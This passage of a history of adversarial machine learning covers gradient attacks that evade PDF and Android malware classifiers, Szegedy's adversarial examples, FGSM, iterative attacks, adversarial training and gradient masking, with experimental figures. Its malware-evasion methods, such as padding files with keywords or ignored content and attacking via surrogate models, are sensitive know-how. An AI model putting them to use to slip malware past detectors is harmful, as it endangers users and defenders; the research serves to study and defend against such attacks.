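For that experiment, Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious PDFs from a public malware archive and 500 benign ones from the web. Their features, which Maiorca and others at Cagliari had developed, counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. They did not attack the Tübingen detector itself. An attacker can raise the keyword counts by adding a new version to the file, which the PDF format allows, but removing objects could corrupt the file. The attack could therefore only increase the counts, and d_max was the number of keywords the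 attacker could add, from 0 to 50.

Biggio and colleagues randomly split the files into training and test sets of 500 each and averaged the results over five such splits. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files, and measured how the share of missed malware grew with the number of added keywords.

The attack almost always evaded the linear machine after adding 5 to 10 keywords, however strongly the machine was regularised. It usually kept adding "/Linearized", a keyword that marks files arranged for quick viewing on the web. The RBF machine was somewhat harder to evade, as Šrndić and Laskov had said, but a gradient attack that added enough keywords could still get malware past it. With the density term set to λ = 500, the attack succeeded significantly more often against an RBF machine with γ = 1, even though the ban on removing keywords made it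 difficult to imitate benign files. Against the linear machine, the density term reduced the attack's success because it diverted the changes from the most direct route.

The neural network at first seemed much more robust than either support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the network's output, where the search stopped after a few steps without finding a suitable change. Once they added the density term, many more malicious files evaded the network. The apparent robustness was an early case of what researchers later called gradient masking. If they had tested the network only without that term, they would have made much the same mistake as Šrndić and Laskov.

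They then repeated the attacks without access to the trained classifier. The attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, and collected 100 files, a fifth of the number in the target's training set. The attacker labelled these files with the target's outputs and trained a surrogate on them. Attacks designed against the surrogate worked nearly as well on the target as attacks with full knowledge. Using the true labels made little difference, since the target classified almost all the files correctly. This was an early demonstration of transfer, but only between classifiers of the same type trained on different data.

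The experiment used only about 250 benign files in each test set, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% corresponds to about one file, and the thresholds depended on very few examples. The features also differed from those of the Tübingen detector, so the experiment did not test how that detector would fare against a gradient attack. Still, the results showed that nonlinearity alone does not protect a classifier, which undermined the explanation Šrndić and Laskov had given.

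Biggio and colleagues proposed several defences but tested none of them. One was to draw the boundary more tightly around legitimate samples, so that the classifier rejects inputs from regions where it has seen almost no data. An attacker would then have to imitate legitimate files, which is not always possible when the file must also carry working malware. Another defence was to model the distribution of attacks explicitly. They also suggested adding the generated attack samples to the training set, which is the basic idea of adversarial training. Lowd and Meek had already retrained spam filters on messages with added good words, but here the samples would come from a gradient attack on the classifier. Biggio and colleagues warned that greater security would probably mean more false alarms.

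### From feature counts to working malware, 2013–2017

The PDF experiment altered lists of keyword counts, so an attacker would still have to produce a matching file. Biggio and colleagues considered this straightforward for PDFs and spam, but noted that some more complex features, such as n-grams (short runs of consecutive symbols), are not easy to turn back into a real file or message. In *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), also of the Cagliari group, introduced "reverse mimicry", a method that needs no gradient. The attacker hides malware inside a benign PDF, leaving the PDF's structure largely intact. They tested the method with real samples against several detectors that relied on structure and found that it could easily defeat them.

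In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that estimates how likely a PDF is to be malicious. PDFrate used 202 features and a nonlinear classifier, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that vote on each file. Šrndić and Laskov inserted dummy content that PDF readers ignore, which let them change the values of about a sixth of the features freely and increase those of another sixth. One of their two attacks imitated benign files, and the other targeted a surrogate model. As Biggio and Roli note, the second was the gradient attack of 2013, which had been prompted by a claim Šrndić and Laskov made.

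An attacker who knew only the features could reduce PDFrate's scores on 100 malicious files from almost 100% to a median of about 33%. An attacker who also knew the type of classifier and had the training data could reduce the median to about 28%. PDFrate decides by majority vote, so more than half of the altered files would have passed as benign. Šrndić and Laskov described this as the first automated practical attack on a deployed learned classifier made without knowledge of the trained model. They also released their software.

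They also tested a defence that PDFrate's developers had proposed, adding a small number of expected attack samples to the training data. It worked when the real attack exactly matched the expected one. Against any other attack it gave essentially no benefit, and detection accuracy fell below 10%. The result gave reason to doubt that training on attack samples would protect classifiers, though this defence was built around a single attack that its developers had chosen in advance.

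The Cagliari group meanwhile simplified its method in a 2015 paper on choosing features that are harder to attack. Zhang, Biggio and others dropped the density term and started the search from a sample the classifier already accepted as legitimate. The attacker no longer has to cross a flat region to reach the legitimate side of the boundary, because the search begins there.

By 2017 the group had moved on to Android apps. Biggio describes tests on Drebin, a malware detector that runs on a phone and uses a linear support vector machine, with data from about 5,600 malicious and 121,000 benign apps. Demontis, Biggio and colleagues attacked the detector both with full knowledge of it and through surrogate models. They then trained a version called Sec-SVM that limits the size of each weight, so that an attacker has to alter many more features. Researchers had used rules of thumb to spread weights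 more evenly since before 2010. Biggio and Roli report that Sec-SVM, which is based on the link between worst-case training and regularisation, did significantly better than those earlier methods.

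## 2013–2014: The Google, New York and Montreal paper on deep networks

Christian Szegedy, a computer-vision researcher at Google, found the same weakness in deep networks, though he wasn't thinking about spammers or malware authors. In *Christian Szegedy*, an undated interview published by the data-labelling company Scale AI, he dates the discovery to 2011. He and his manager planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he was "too lazy" to write it. Later Wojciech Zaremba of New York University proposed a joint paper on intriguing properties of networks. Several planned contributors dropped out, some because their material wasn't interesting enough, and the paper ended up mostly about adversarial examples.

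The date rests on Szegedy's memory, and other accounts differ. *Fooling the machine*, in Popular Science, reported that the Google team waited two years after the discovery, until 2014, to publish because they wanted to make sure it was not an anomaly. That seems to put the discovery in 2012. But the paper first went online in December 2013, and two years before that is late 2011, so the two dates may not conflict. The accounts do give conflicting reasons for the delay. The published paper's section on adversarial examples is headed "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", which supports Szegedy's version.

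*What are adversarial examples* (Chadha, 2020), a set of notes on a lecture Ian Goodfellow gave at Stanford, describes how the discovery happened. Szegedy wanted to understand how his network recognised objects, so he used gradients to alter a picture of one object until the network recognised a different one. The picture still looked almost the same, and at first this seemed to be a bug. The notes date this to 2013, when Goodfellow was at the University of Montreal, so he presumably heard the story from Szegedy.

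The paper had seven authors. Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and Dumitru Erhan were affiliated with Google, Zaremba and Joan Bruna with New York University, and Goodfellow with the University of Montreal. Rob Fergus was affiliated with both New York University and Facebook. They presented the work in 2014 at ICLR, a new conference on deep learning.

### Single units and random directions

The first of the paper's two findings concerned how researchers interpret a network's units, not attacks. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, one per unit. Researchers often interpreted a unit by finding the images that produced its highest values. If those images all showed white flowers, they concluded that the unit detected white flowers.

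Szegedy and colleagues tried the same procedure with random mixtures of units. If φ(x) is the list of numbers a layer produces for image x, the usual method is to look for images with a high value in one position of the list. They instead chose a random list of weights v and looked for images with a high value of φ(x)·v. These images also had something in common. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one random mixture picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the 2012 ImageNet photo-recognition competition, another picked out white dogs.

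"Intriguing properties of neural networks" concluded that a layer's information lies in the layer as a whole, and that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of them. The evidence was rows of images for readers to compare by eye. The comparison does show that a common theme among the images that activate a unit most strongly is weak evidence that the network uses that unit to detect the theme.

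### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

The second finding concerned the network's final answer. Szegedy and colleagues started from an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The condition f(x + r) = l is hard to handle directly because a label jumps from one value to another and has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced it with the network's loss for the chosen label, which falls smoothly as the network comes to favour that label:

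minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The constant c determines how heavily the objective penalises changes to the image. For a given c, the researchers solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and so needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent. They used a "box-constrained" version, which keeps every pixel value in range. They then repeated the optimisation with other values of c, a procedure called a line search.

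The four-feature classifier from the background section shows what the search does. It gave its input a score of 0.35 and the label A. If the probability of label B is 1/(1 + eᵍ), where g is the score, the loss for label B is log(1 + eᵍ), and the best change for each c is as follows:

| c | Length of the change (L2) | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | −1.18 | B |
| 2 | 0.109 | −0.11 | B |
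| 2.1 | 0.087 | −0.02 | B |
| 2.2 | 0.065 | 0.07 | A |

If c is too low, the change is larger than necessary, and if c is too high, the label stays the same. The search converges on c ≈ 2.12, where the change has length 0.082, the smallest that reaches the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they looked for the minimum c that works, but the formula as printed requires the maximum. The method finds the exact smallest change here because the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where the search could get stuck. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the result there is only approximate, and a smaller change may exist.

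Szegedy and colleagues fixed the target label and minimised the change to the image, nearly the reverse of the Cagliari attack, which minimised the score within a fixed budget. Their method needs no budget, and it gives the approximate distance from each image to the nearest input with the chosen label. But the resulting example lies just across the decision boundary, so a slightly different network may well classify it correctly.

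### Ostriches, cars and digits

Szegedy and colleagues reported that for every network and every sample they studied, they could find an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. The best-known examples are photographs altered to fool AlexNet. The network correctly classified the originals, including a school bus and a building, but labelled every altered version "ostrich". The researchers said they chose the photographs at random and made no selection afterwards.

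They measured distortion as the root mean square of the pixel changes, which is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels. The average for 64 AlexNet examples was 0.0065, or less than two levels on the usual 255-level brightness scale. They also fooled a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights, which Google researchers had trained on some ten million YouTube images.

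The measurements on handwritten digits were more systematic. For several classifiers, Szegedy and colleagues calculated the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training images down to zero:

| Classifier | Test error on unaltered digits | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, very heavy weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
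| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The autoencoder, a network that first learns to reconstruct its inputs, was somewhat harder to fool than the ordinary networks, with little loss of accuracy. The heavily penalised linear classifier took the largest changes to fool, but it misclassified a fifth of the unaltered digits. The lightly penalised one was about as easy to fool as the deeper networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy built on that vulnerability of linear models a year later, when they traced adversarial examples to linear behaviour.

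The digits needed about nine times as much distortion per pixel as the photographs. This does not mean that AlexNet was nine times more fragile, because a digit has only 784 pixel values, while AlexNet takes in about 150,000. If the paper used the same formula for both, the total L2 change was about 1.6 for a digit and 2.5 for a photograph. The change to the photograph is harder to see because it is spread over far more values.

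### Do other networks make the same mistakes?

To find out whether adversarial examples came from accidents of one network's training, Szegedy and colleagues checked whether each network also misclassified the examples made for the others. The network with 100 units per layer misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for the network with 200 units, and the 200-unit network misclassified 6.6% of those made for the 100-unit network. Neither network made any errors on the unaltered training images, or on the same images with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, which distorted them more than the adversarial changes did.

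The examples made for the 100-unit network had no visible effect on the heavily penalised linear classifier. It misclassified 21.1% of them and 21.2% of the unaltered images, so its error rate on them is not evidence of transfer. However, both deep networks misclassified about 48% of the examples made for that linear classifier. Those examples contained more distortion, 0.14 on average, but random noise with a distortion of 0.3 produced error rates of only about 5%.

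A harder test used networks that had no training data in common. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, then made adversarial examples from the separate test images. The table gives error rates on examples made for the first network, which had two hidden layers of 100 units:

| Change to the test images | First network | Different shape, same half | Same shape, other half |
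|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a "relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different data. This overstates the result for the smallest changes. The network trained on the other half of the data misclassified 5.9% of these examples, only 3.5 percentage points more than with random noise. When the researchers made the changes larger without altering their direction, the error rate rose to 43%. The second network's decision boundary evidently lay in much the same direction, but a little farther away.

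The enlarged examples also show that an attacker without the target's weights should push an input well past the decision boundary, as in the Cagliari attack, instead of looking for the smallest change.

All these transfer results come from small networks without convolutional layers, which image classifiers use to apply the same filters across a picture. Szegedy and colleagues had no figures for convolutional networks on digits, and wrote only that their first experiments with AlexNet suggested similar behaviour.

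### Pockets near every image

The network's ability to classify new images well seemed to contradict its failure on almost identical copies. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to nearly every image, much as rational numbers make up a negligible share of the number line but occur in every interval. If so, random noise would almost never produce one, but an optimiser could find one every time. They said they did not know how common adversarial examples are.

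The paper's comparison of adversarial examples to the rational numbers is not exact. These networks compute continuous functions, so if an input lies beyond the decision boundary, all inputs close enough to it do as well. Adversarial examples therefore fill small regions of nonzero volume, whereas irrational numbers separate any two rational ones. The paper also calls the mapping from images to labels "fairly discontinuous", which makes sense only if it means the network's output can change very steeply.

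Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. Multiplied together, the limits for all eight layers come to several hundred thousand, so a tiny change to the pixels could in principle cause a huge change in the output. They pointed out that high limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist, though low enough limits would rule them out. They proposed penalising high limits during training but did not test this.

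*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested a simpler explanation. Even ten million training images leave large gaps around every image, and ordinary training does not constrain how the network behaves in those gaps. On this view, a network with adversarial examples is "doing exactly what it's designed to do".

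### The first attempt to train a deep network on its own adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples. Vision researchers already shifted and distorted training images to make networks more reliable, but they drew these distortions from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of what the network had learned. Adversarial examples target the network's current weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues compared this to hard-negative mining, in which developers find the training examples a model gets wrong and give them more weight in the next round.

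The experiment used a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training data. The finished network had a test error below 1.2%. Networks of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and about 1.3% with carefully tuned dropout, which switches off random units during training.

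Szegedy and colleagues reduced the error only when they made adversarial examples for the hidden layers as well as the images. For a hidden layer, they took the numbers it produced for a digit and searched for a small change that would make the remaining layers give the wrong label. They then trained the layers above on the altered numbers, with the correct label. Each layer had its own pool of examples, and training alternated between updating the pools and updating the weights. Examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than altered images or examples for the lower layers, though the researchers left a systematic comparison for later.

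The gain over dropout was small. On the 10,000 standard test images, 1.3% is about 130 errors and 1.2% is 120, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gain over weight decay alone, at least 40 errors, is more convincing, but it may not apply to other data. Goodfellow said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ian Goodfellow* that training against weak adversarial examples had repeatedly improved accuracy on clean handwritten digits, but that this had not held up on other datasets or against stronger attacks.

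Szegedy and colleagues reported the trained network's accuracy only on clean inputs, and did not say whether it was harder to fool. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, the training may have been "just shifting around the adversarial examples". Goodfellow describes his own 2014 classifier as the first adversarially trained one to show resistance to some adversarial examples. The 2013 experiment does not contradict him, because it did not measure resistance.

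The method was also too slow for large networks. Each adversarial example required an L-BFGS optimisation for every value of c, and each optimisation took many passes through the network. The examples became outdated as the weights changed. Replacing only part of the pool at a time reduced the work, but the method was still too slow for a dataset like ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called the 2013 procedure impractical because it ran this optimisation inside the training loop, and they replaced it with a single gradient step.

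## 2014–2016: Google makes adversarial training fast enough to use

Ian Goodfellow had joined his co-authors Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy at Google by December 2014, when *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* went online. Their one-step attack was fast enough to run inside the training loop, unlike the L-BFGS search of 2013. They derived the attack from a new explanation of why adversarial examples exist, though researchers still dispute that explanation.

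### Many small changes add up

An ordinary image file stores each brightness value as one of 256 levels, so it discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. Differences that small should not affect a classifier's answer, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed why they might change the answer of a linear classifier.

An attacker who can change each input by at most ε can shift a linear unit's output by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the maximum shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same.

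For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. If the output is the score of a logistic classifier, this reduces a probability of 99% to less than 4%. For a photograph with 150,000 values and the same average weight, changing each value by only about 0.0005, far less than the file can record, would produce the same shift.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas many researchers had blamed extreme nonlinearity. They said designers deliberately choose nearly linear components, such as ReLU units, because these are easy to train. The maxout unit, which Goodfellow and others had introduced in 2013, is another example, since it outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid networks usually operate in the middle of the S-curve, which is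 almost straight.

This view could also explain transfer. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and a second network with roughly similar slopes will misclassify many of them. The three researchers suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. They tested this with adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When a linear classifier also misclassified one, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a radial basis function network. They conceded that linearity did not account for all the shared mistakes.

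### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network's loss J is not linear, but for a small change η to an image x it may be nearly so:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ(x)

The slopes now play the role of the weights, so the best change under a limit of ε per pixel is ε times the sign of each slope. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly for a linear classifier, as in the background section's attack on the four-feature classifier, which used ε = 0.05. For a deep network it only estimates that change, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the slopes change within the budget.

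With ε = 0.25, FGSM made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of handwritten digits and a maxout network misclassify 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. Photographs needed a much smaller change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed how GoogLeNet, Google's ImageNet classifier, labeled a photograph with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

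### A fresh attack at every training step

For adversarial training, they averaged the loss on each image and the loss on its FGSM version:

J̃(θ, x, y) = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5, their first guess, and tried no other value. The pass that computes the weight gradients for the unaltered images can also produce the input gradients, so the method takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training. The program generates new attacks at every step, so they target the current weights.

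For a linear classifier, adversarial training works much like training the worst-case support vector machines of 2009. It is milder than a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which applies no matter how confident the classifier is. In a maxout network, this penalty left the training error above 5% with a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

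Adversarial training lowered a maxout network's test error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%, but with it the error averaged 0.782% over five runs. That was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged. The difference from an earlier result of 0.79% was not statistically significant.

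The effect on robustness was much larger, with the error rate on FGSM examples falling from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size made little difference, because random changes mostly cancel out. It left error rates of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

However, the researchers trained and tested the network with the same one-step attack. They did not try an attack with many steps, so 17.9% is only a lower bound on the error rate an attacker could cause within that budget. Examples made for the undefended network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made from its own gradients. This should have raised suspicion, because an attacker who knows a network's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

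### Many small steps and an office printer

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended FGSM to many steps. Alexey Kurakin and Samy Bengio worked at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group, while Goodfellow had by then moved to OpenAI. Their basic iterative method starts at the original image X and repeats

X_new = Clip(X_old + α · sign(∇J(X_old, y)))

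If a pixel is more than ε from its original value, the Clip function moves it back to the limit. The function also keeps all values between 0 and 255. The step size α was one brightness level, and an attack with ε = 16 took 20 steps. Under an L-infinity constraint, clipping is the same as projection, so the method has the same structure as the 2013 Cagliari attack, except that it omits the density term and uses the sign of the gradient instead of a rescaled gradient.

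The three researchers also introduced a version of the attack that alters an image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has many similar classes, and an ordinary attack may only make a network confuse two breeds of sled dog. This version produces more striking errors, such as mistaking a dog for an airplane.

They wanted to know whether adversarial examples survive a camera, since earlier attacks on neural networks had fed the altered file straight into the classifier. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone, and cropped the pictures automatically using QR codes in the corners of each page. Inception v3, another Google classifier, then labelled the pictures. Each row of the table shows its accuracy on 102 randomly chosen images with ε = 16:

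| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of clean prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterative least-likely | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The iterative attack that worked best on image files worked worst once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks rely on subtle patterns that printing and photography tend to destroy. FGSM's cruder changes survived, though with ε = 2 they reduced accuracy only from 65.7% to 54.5%. The researchers also fooled a phone app that ran a different model from the one they had designed the attack for. Sharif and colleagues had already submitted a paper in which they fooled face-recognition systems with printed spectacle frames.

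*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment and got a different result. Printing destroyed the changes made by plain FGSM and PGD, and the classifier labelled the photographed images correctly. Attacks that accounted for the printing distortions often reduced accuracy to zero. The model, printer and camera may therefore affect how well a simple attack survives being printed and photographed.

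### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Researchers had so far tried adversarial training only on small datasets. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to Inception v3 and ImageNet. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs according to their average and spread over the current batch. They found it important to put clean and adversarial images in the same batch. Each batch had 32 images, and they replaced 16 of these with adversarial versions. The loss was

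Loss = (Σ L_clean + λ Σ L_adv) / ((m − k) + λk)

with m = 32 images in total, k = 16 adversarial ones and λ = 0.3. The adversarial half therefore made up 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the total weight, compared with 50% in the 2014 experiments. Replacing all 32 images cost more than another percentage point of clean accuracy and brought no real gain in robustness.

A network trained with a single value of ε resisted only changes of that size, so the researchers drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for every image. They also trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 steps, which let them start many experiments from the same partly trained network. Their training attack was a single step toward the least likely class. The table shows accuracy with and without adversarial training, with ε = 16 for the attacks:

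| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step toward the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Training on one-step adversarial examples made the network robust to the one-step attack but lowered its clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On handwritten digits, adversarial training had improved clean accuracy, and Kurakin and colleagues suspected that it helps mainly when a network would otherwise overfit. One-step training gave practically no protection against iterative attacks. Training on iterative examples took a lot of computation, significantly reduced clean accuracy and didn't make the network robust. They guessed that much larger networks might be necessary, though Mądry's group got iterative training to work on smaller images the next year.

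They found the transfer results somewhat reassuring. Between undefended networks, 47% to 59% of successful FGSM examples transferred, compared with 9% to 15% of iterative least-likely examples. An attacker without access to the network's weights would therefore do best with one-step attacks such as FGSM, which the adversarially trained network seemed to resist.

### When the attack gives away the answer

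Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary FGSM examples. It classified FGSM images with ε = 8 more accurately than clean images (88.7% versus 76.6%). FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and its single step alters the image in a simple, predictable way. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to infer the label from the change, and called this "label leaking".

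The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, such as an attack that steps toward the least likely class. They therefore advised against using FGSM with true labels to measure robustness. They rechecked the digit classifier from 2014 and found that it leaked at most 79 labels on 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) challenged their explanation. It reported the same effect in networks trained on attacks that never used the true labels, and attributed it to one-step training in general. After such training, a step along the gradient of a clean image could lower the loss instead of raising it, which would produce the effect even if the network did not decode the label.

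### How one-step training hid the gradients

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that one-step training can succeed in two ways. The network may become robust, or its loss may become so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient step no longer finds an adversarial example. The six researchers came from Stanford, Pennsylvania State University and Google Brain, and included Goodfellow, who had returned to Google.

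An example with one input shows the second case. Let δ be the change to the input, measured so that the budget runs from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

L(δ) = 1 + 0.5δ − δ³

The slope at δ = 0 is 0.5, so FGSM moves the input to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.5, lower than the original 1. The worst permitted change is δ = −1, where the loss is 1.5. Training on the FGSM example never shows the model this worst case.

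Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They compared the directions of the changes made by a one-step attack and a many-step attack, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Adversarial training reduced the average from 0.13 to 0.02, while the average length of the gradients grew from 0.10 to 0.17. Flat regions had stopped the attack in the Cagliari experiments, but here the gradients were steep and misleading, which is another form of gradient masking.

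A small random step before the gradient step gets around this. The attacker moves every pixel by α in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and takes a signed gradient step with the rest of the budget. In the one-input example with α = 0.5, a random step to the left reaches δ = −0.5. The slope there is −0.25, so the gradient step continues to the worst case at δ = −1. After a random step to the right, the gradient step only leads back to the start.

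The table gives error rates for Inception v3 with ε = 16:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, made for Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Examples made for a different network fooled the adversarially trained network more often than examples made from its own gradients. The same anomaly had appeared in the 2014 digit experiment, but it was much smaller there. This overturned the conclusion that the network was safe from attackers who didn't have its weights. Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random step also made the attack stronger, so near the original images the network's gradients were a worse guide for the attack than a random direction.

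Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. In each batch, the adversarial examples come either from the network being trained or from one of several already trained networks. The network being trained cannot weaken attacks that come from other networks, so it has to resist them. A larger network, Inception ResNet v2, had a worst error rate of 34.5% after ordinary one-step adversarial training and 27.0% after ensemble adversarial training, under attacks transferred from networks not used in its training. Its error rate on clean images rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. An attacker with the weights could still fool the ensemble-trained networks about as often as before by using iterative attacks or a random first step.

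Training on the random-step attack did not solve the problem either. A digit classifier trained this way was more than 90% accurate against that attack but only 18% accurate against a 20-step PGD attack.

Google Brain then organised a public contest for the 2017 NIPS conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues described it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), which they wrote with participants from universities such as Tsinghua and Johns Hopkins and companies such as Baidu and Sony. The ensemble-trained network came first among 70 defences in the opening round. Tramèr and colleagues released it afterwards, and most of the top final entries built on it. The overall winner averaged 95.3% accuracy across all attacks, but its lowest accuracy against any attack was 11.8%. The highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from a team that randomly altered each image before passing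 it to the ensemble-trained network.

### Is linearity really the cause?

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin of University College London raised several objections to the linear explanation. They noted that the score w·x can also grow with the number of inputs, in which case the attacker's shift stays the same relative to the score. They enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which gave each image more than fifty times as many values. Making a linear classifier misclassify 99% of the digits still took about the same change per pixel.

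This result weakens the claim that more inputs alone make a classifier easier to fool, but the test is a special case. The extra pixels were interpolated from their neighbours, so they all contributed to the correct answer as strongly as the originals did. If the contributions of different inputs partly cancel, the score grows more slowly than the attacker's shift as inputs are added, and the original argument holds.

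Their second objection was a counterexample showing that linearity and many inputs are not enough to produce adversarial examples. The right half of each image is black in one class and white in the other, and the left half is random noise in both. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which anyone would notice.

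Tanay and Griffin also observed that the changes that fool linear digit classifiers are visible and resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, while those that fool deep networks look like fine noise. They proposed that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data, tilted along directions in which the training images hardly vary.

Mądry's group at MIT looked for the cause in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered small photographs so that a network assigned them randomly chosen labels, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those labels. Almost all the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The alterations must therefore have contained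 patterns that help identify the classes, although people cannot see them. They argued that different networks learn the same fragile patterns, which would explain transfer without relying on linearity. They did not rule out other causes.

Recent work treats linearity as one part of the explanation for adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that linearity makes gradient attacks possible but does not determine which directions a network is sensitive to. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), there is still no consensus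 on why adversarial examples exist. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists local linearity as one of several explanations.

The measurements by Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that the linear account has limits. Even in the ordinary ImageNet network, one-step and many-step attacks moved in only loosely related directions, with an average similarity of 0.13. FGSM can fool such networks even though its straight-line approximation is rough.

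### Google's machines and shared code

The 2014 paper depended little on Google's resources. Most of its experiments used small images, and the authors thanked the developers of Theano and Pylearn2, two software libraries from the University of Montreal, as well as those of Google's DistBelief. The later work on ImageNet relied on Google's resources more heavily. Kurakin and colleagues trained each network on 50 machines that processed 32 images apiece at each step, or 1,600 in total. Over 150,000 steps, that comes to 240 million images, and they repeated the training with different attacks, batch designs and network sizes. Tramèr and colleagues also used 50 machines. Google had also developed the Inception networks, and trained versions were publicly available for other researchers to attack.

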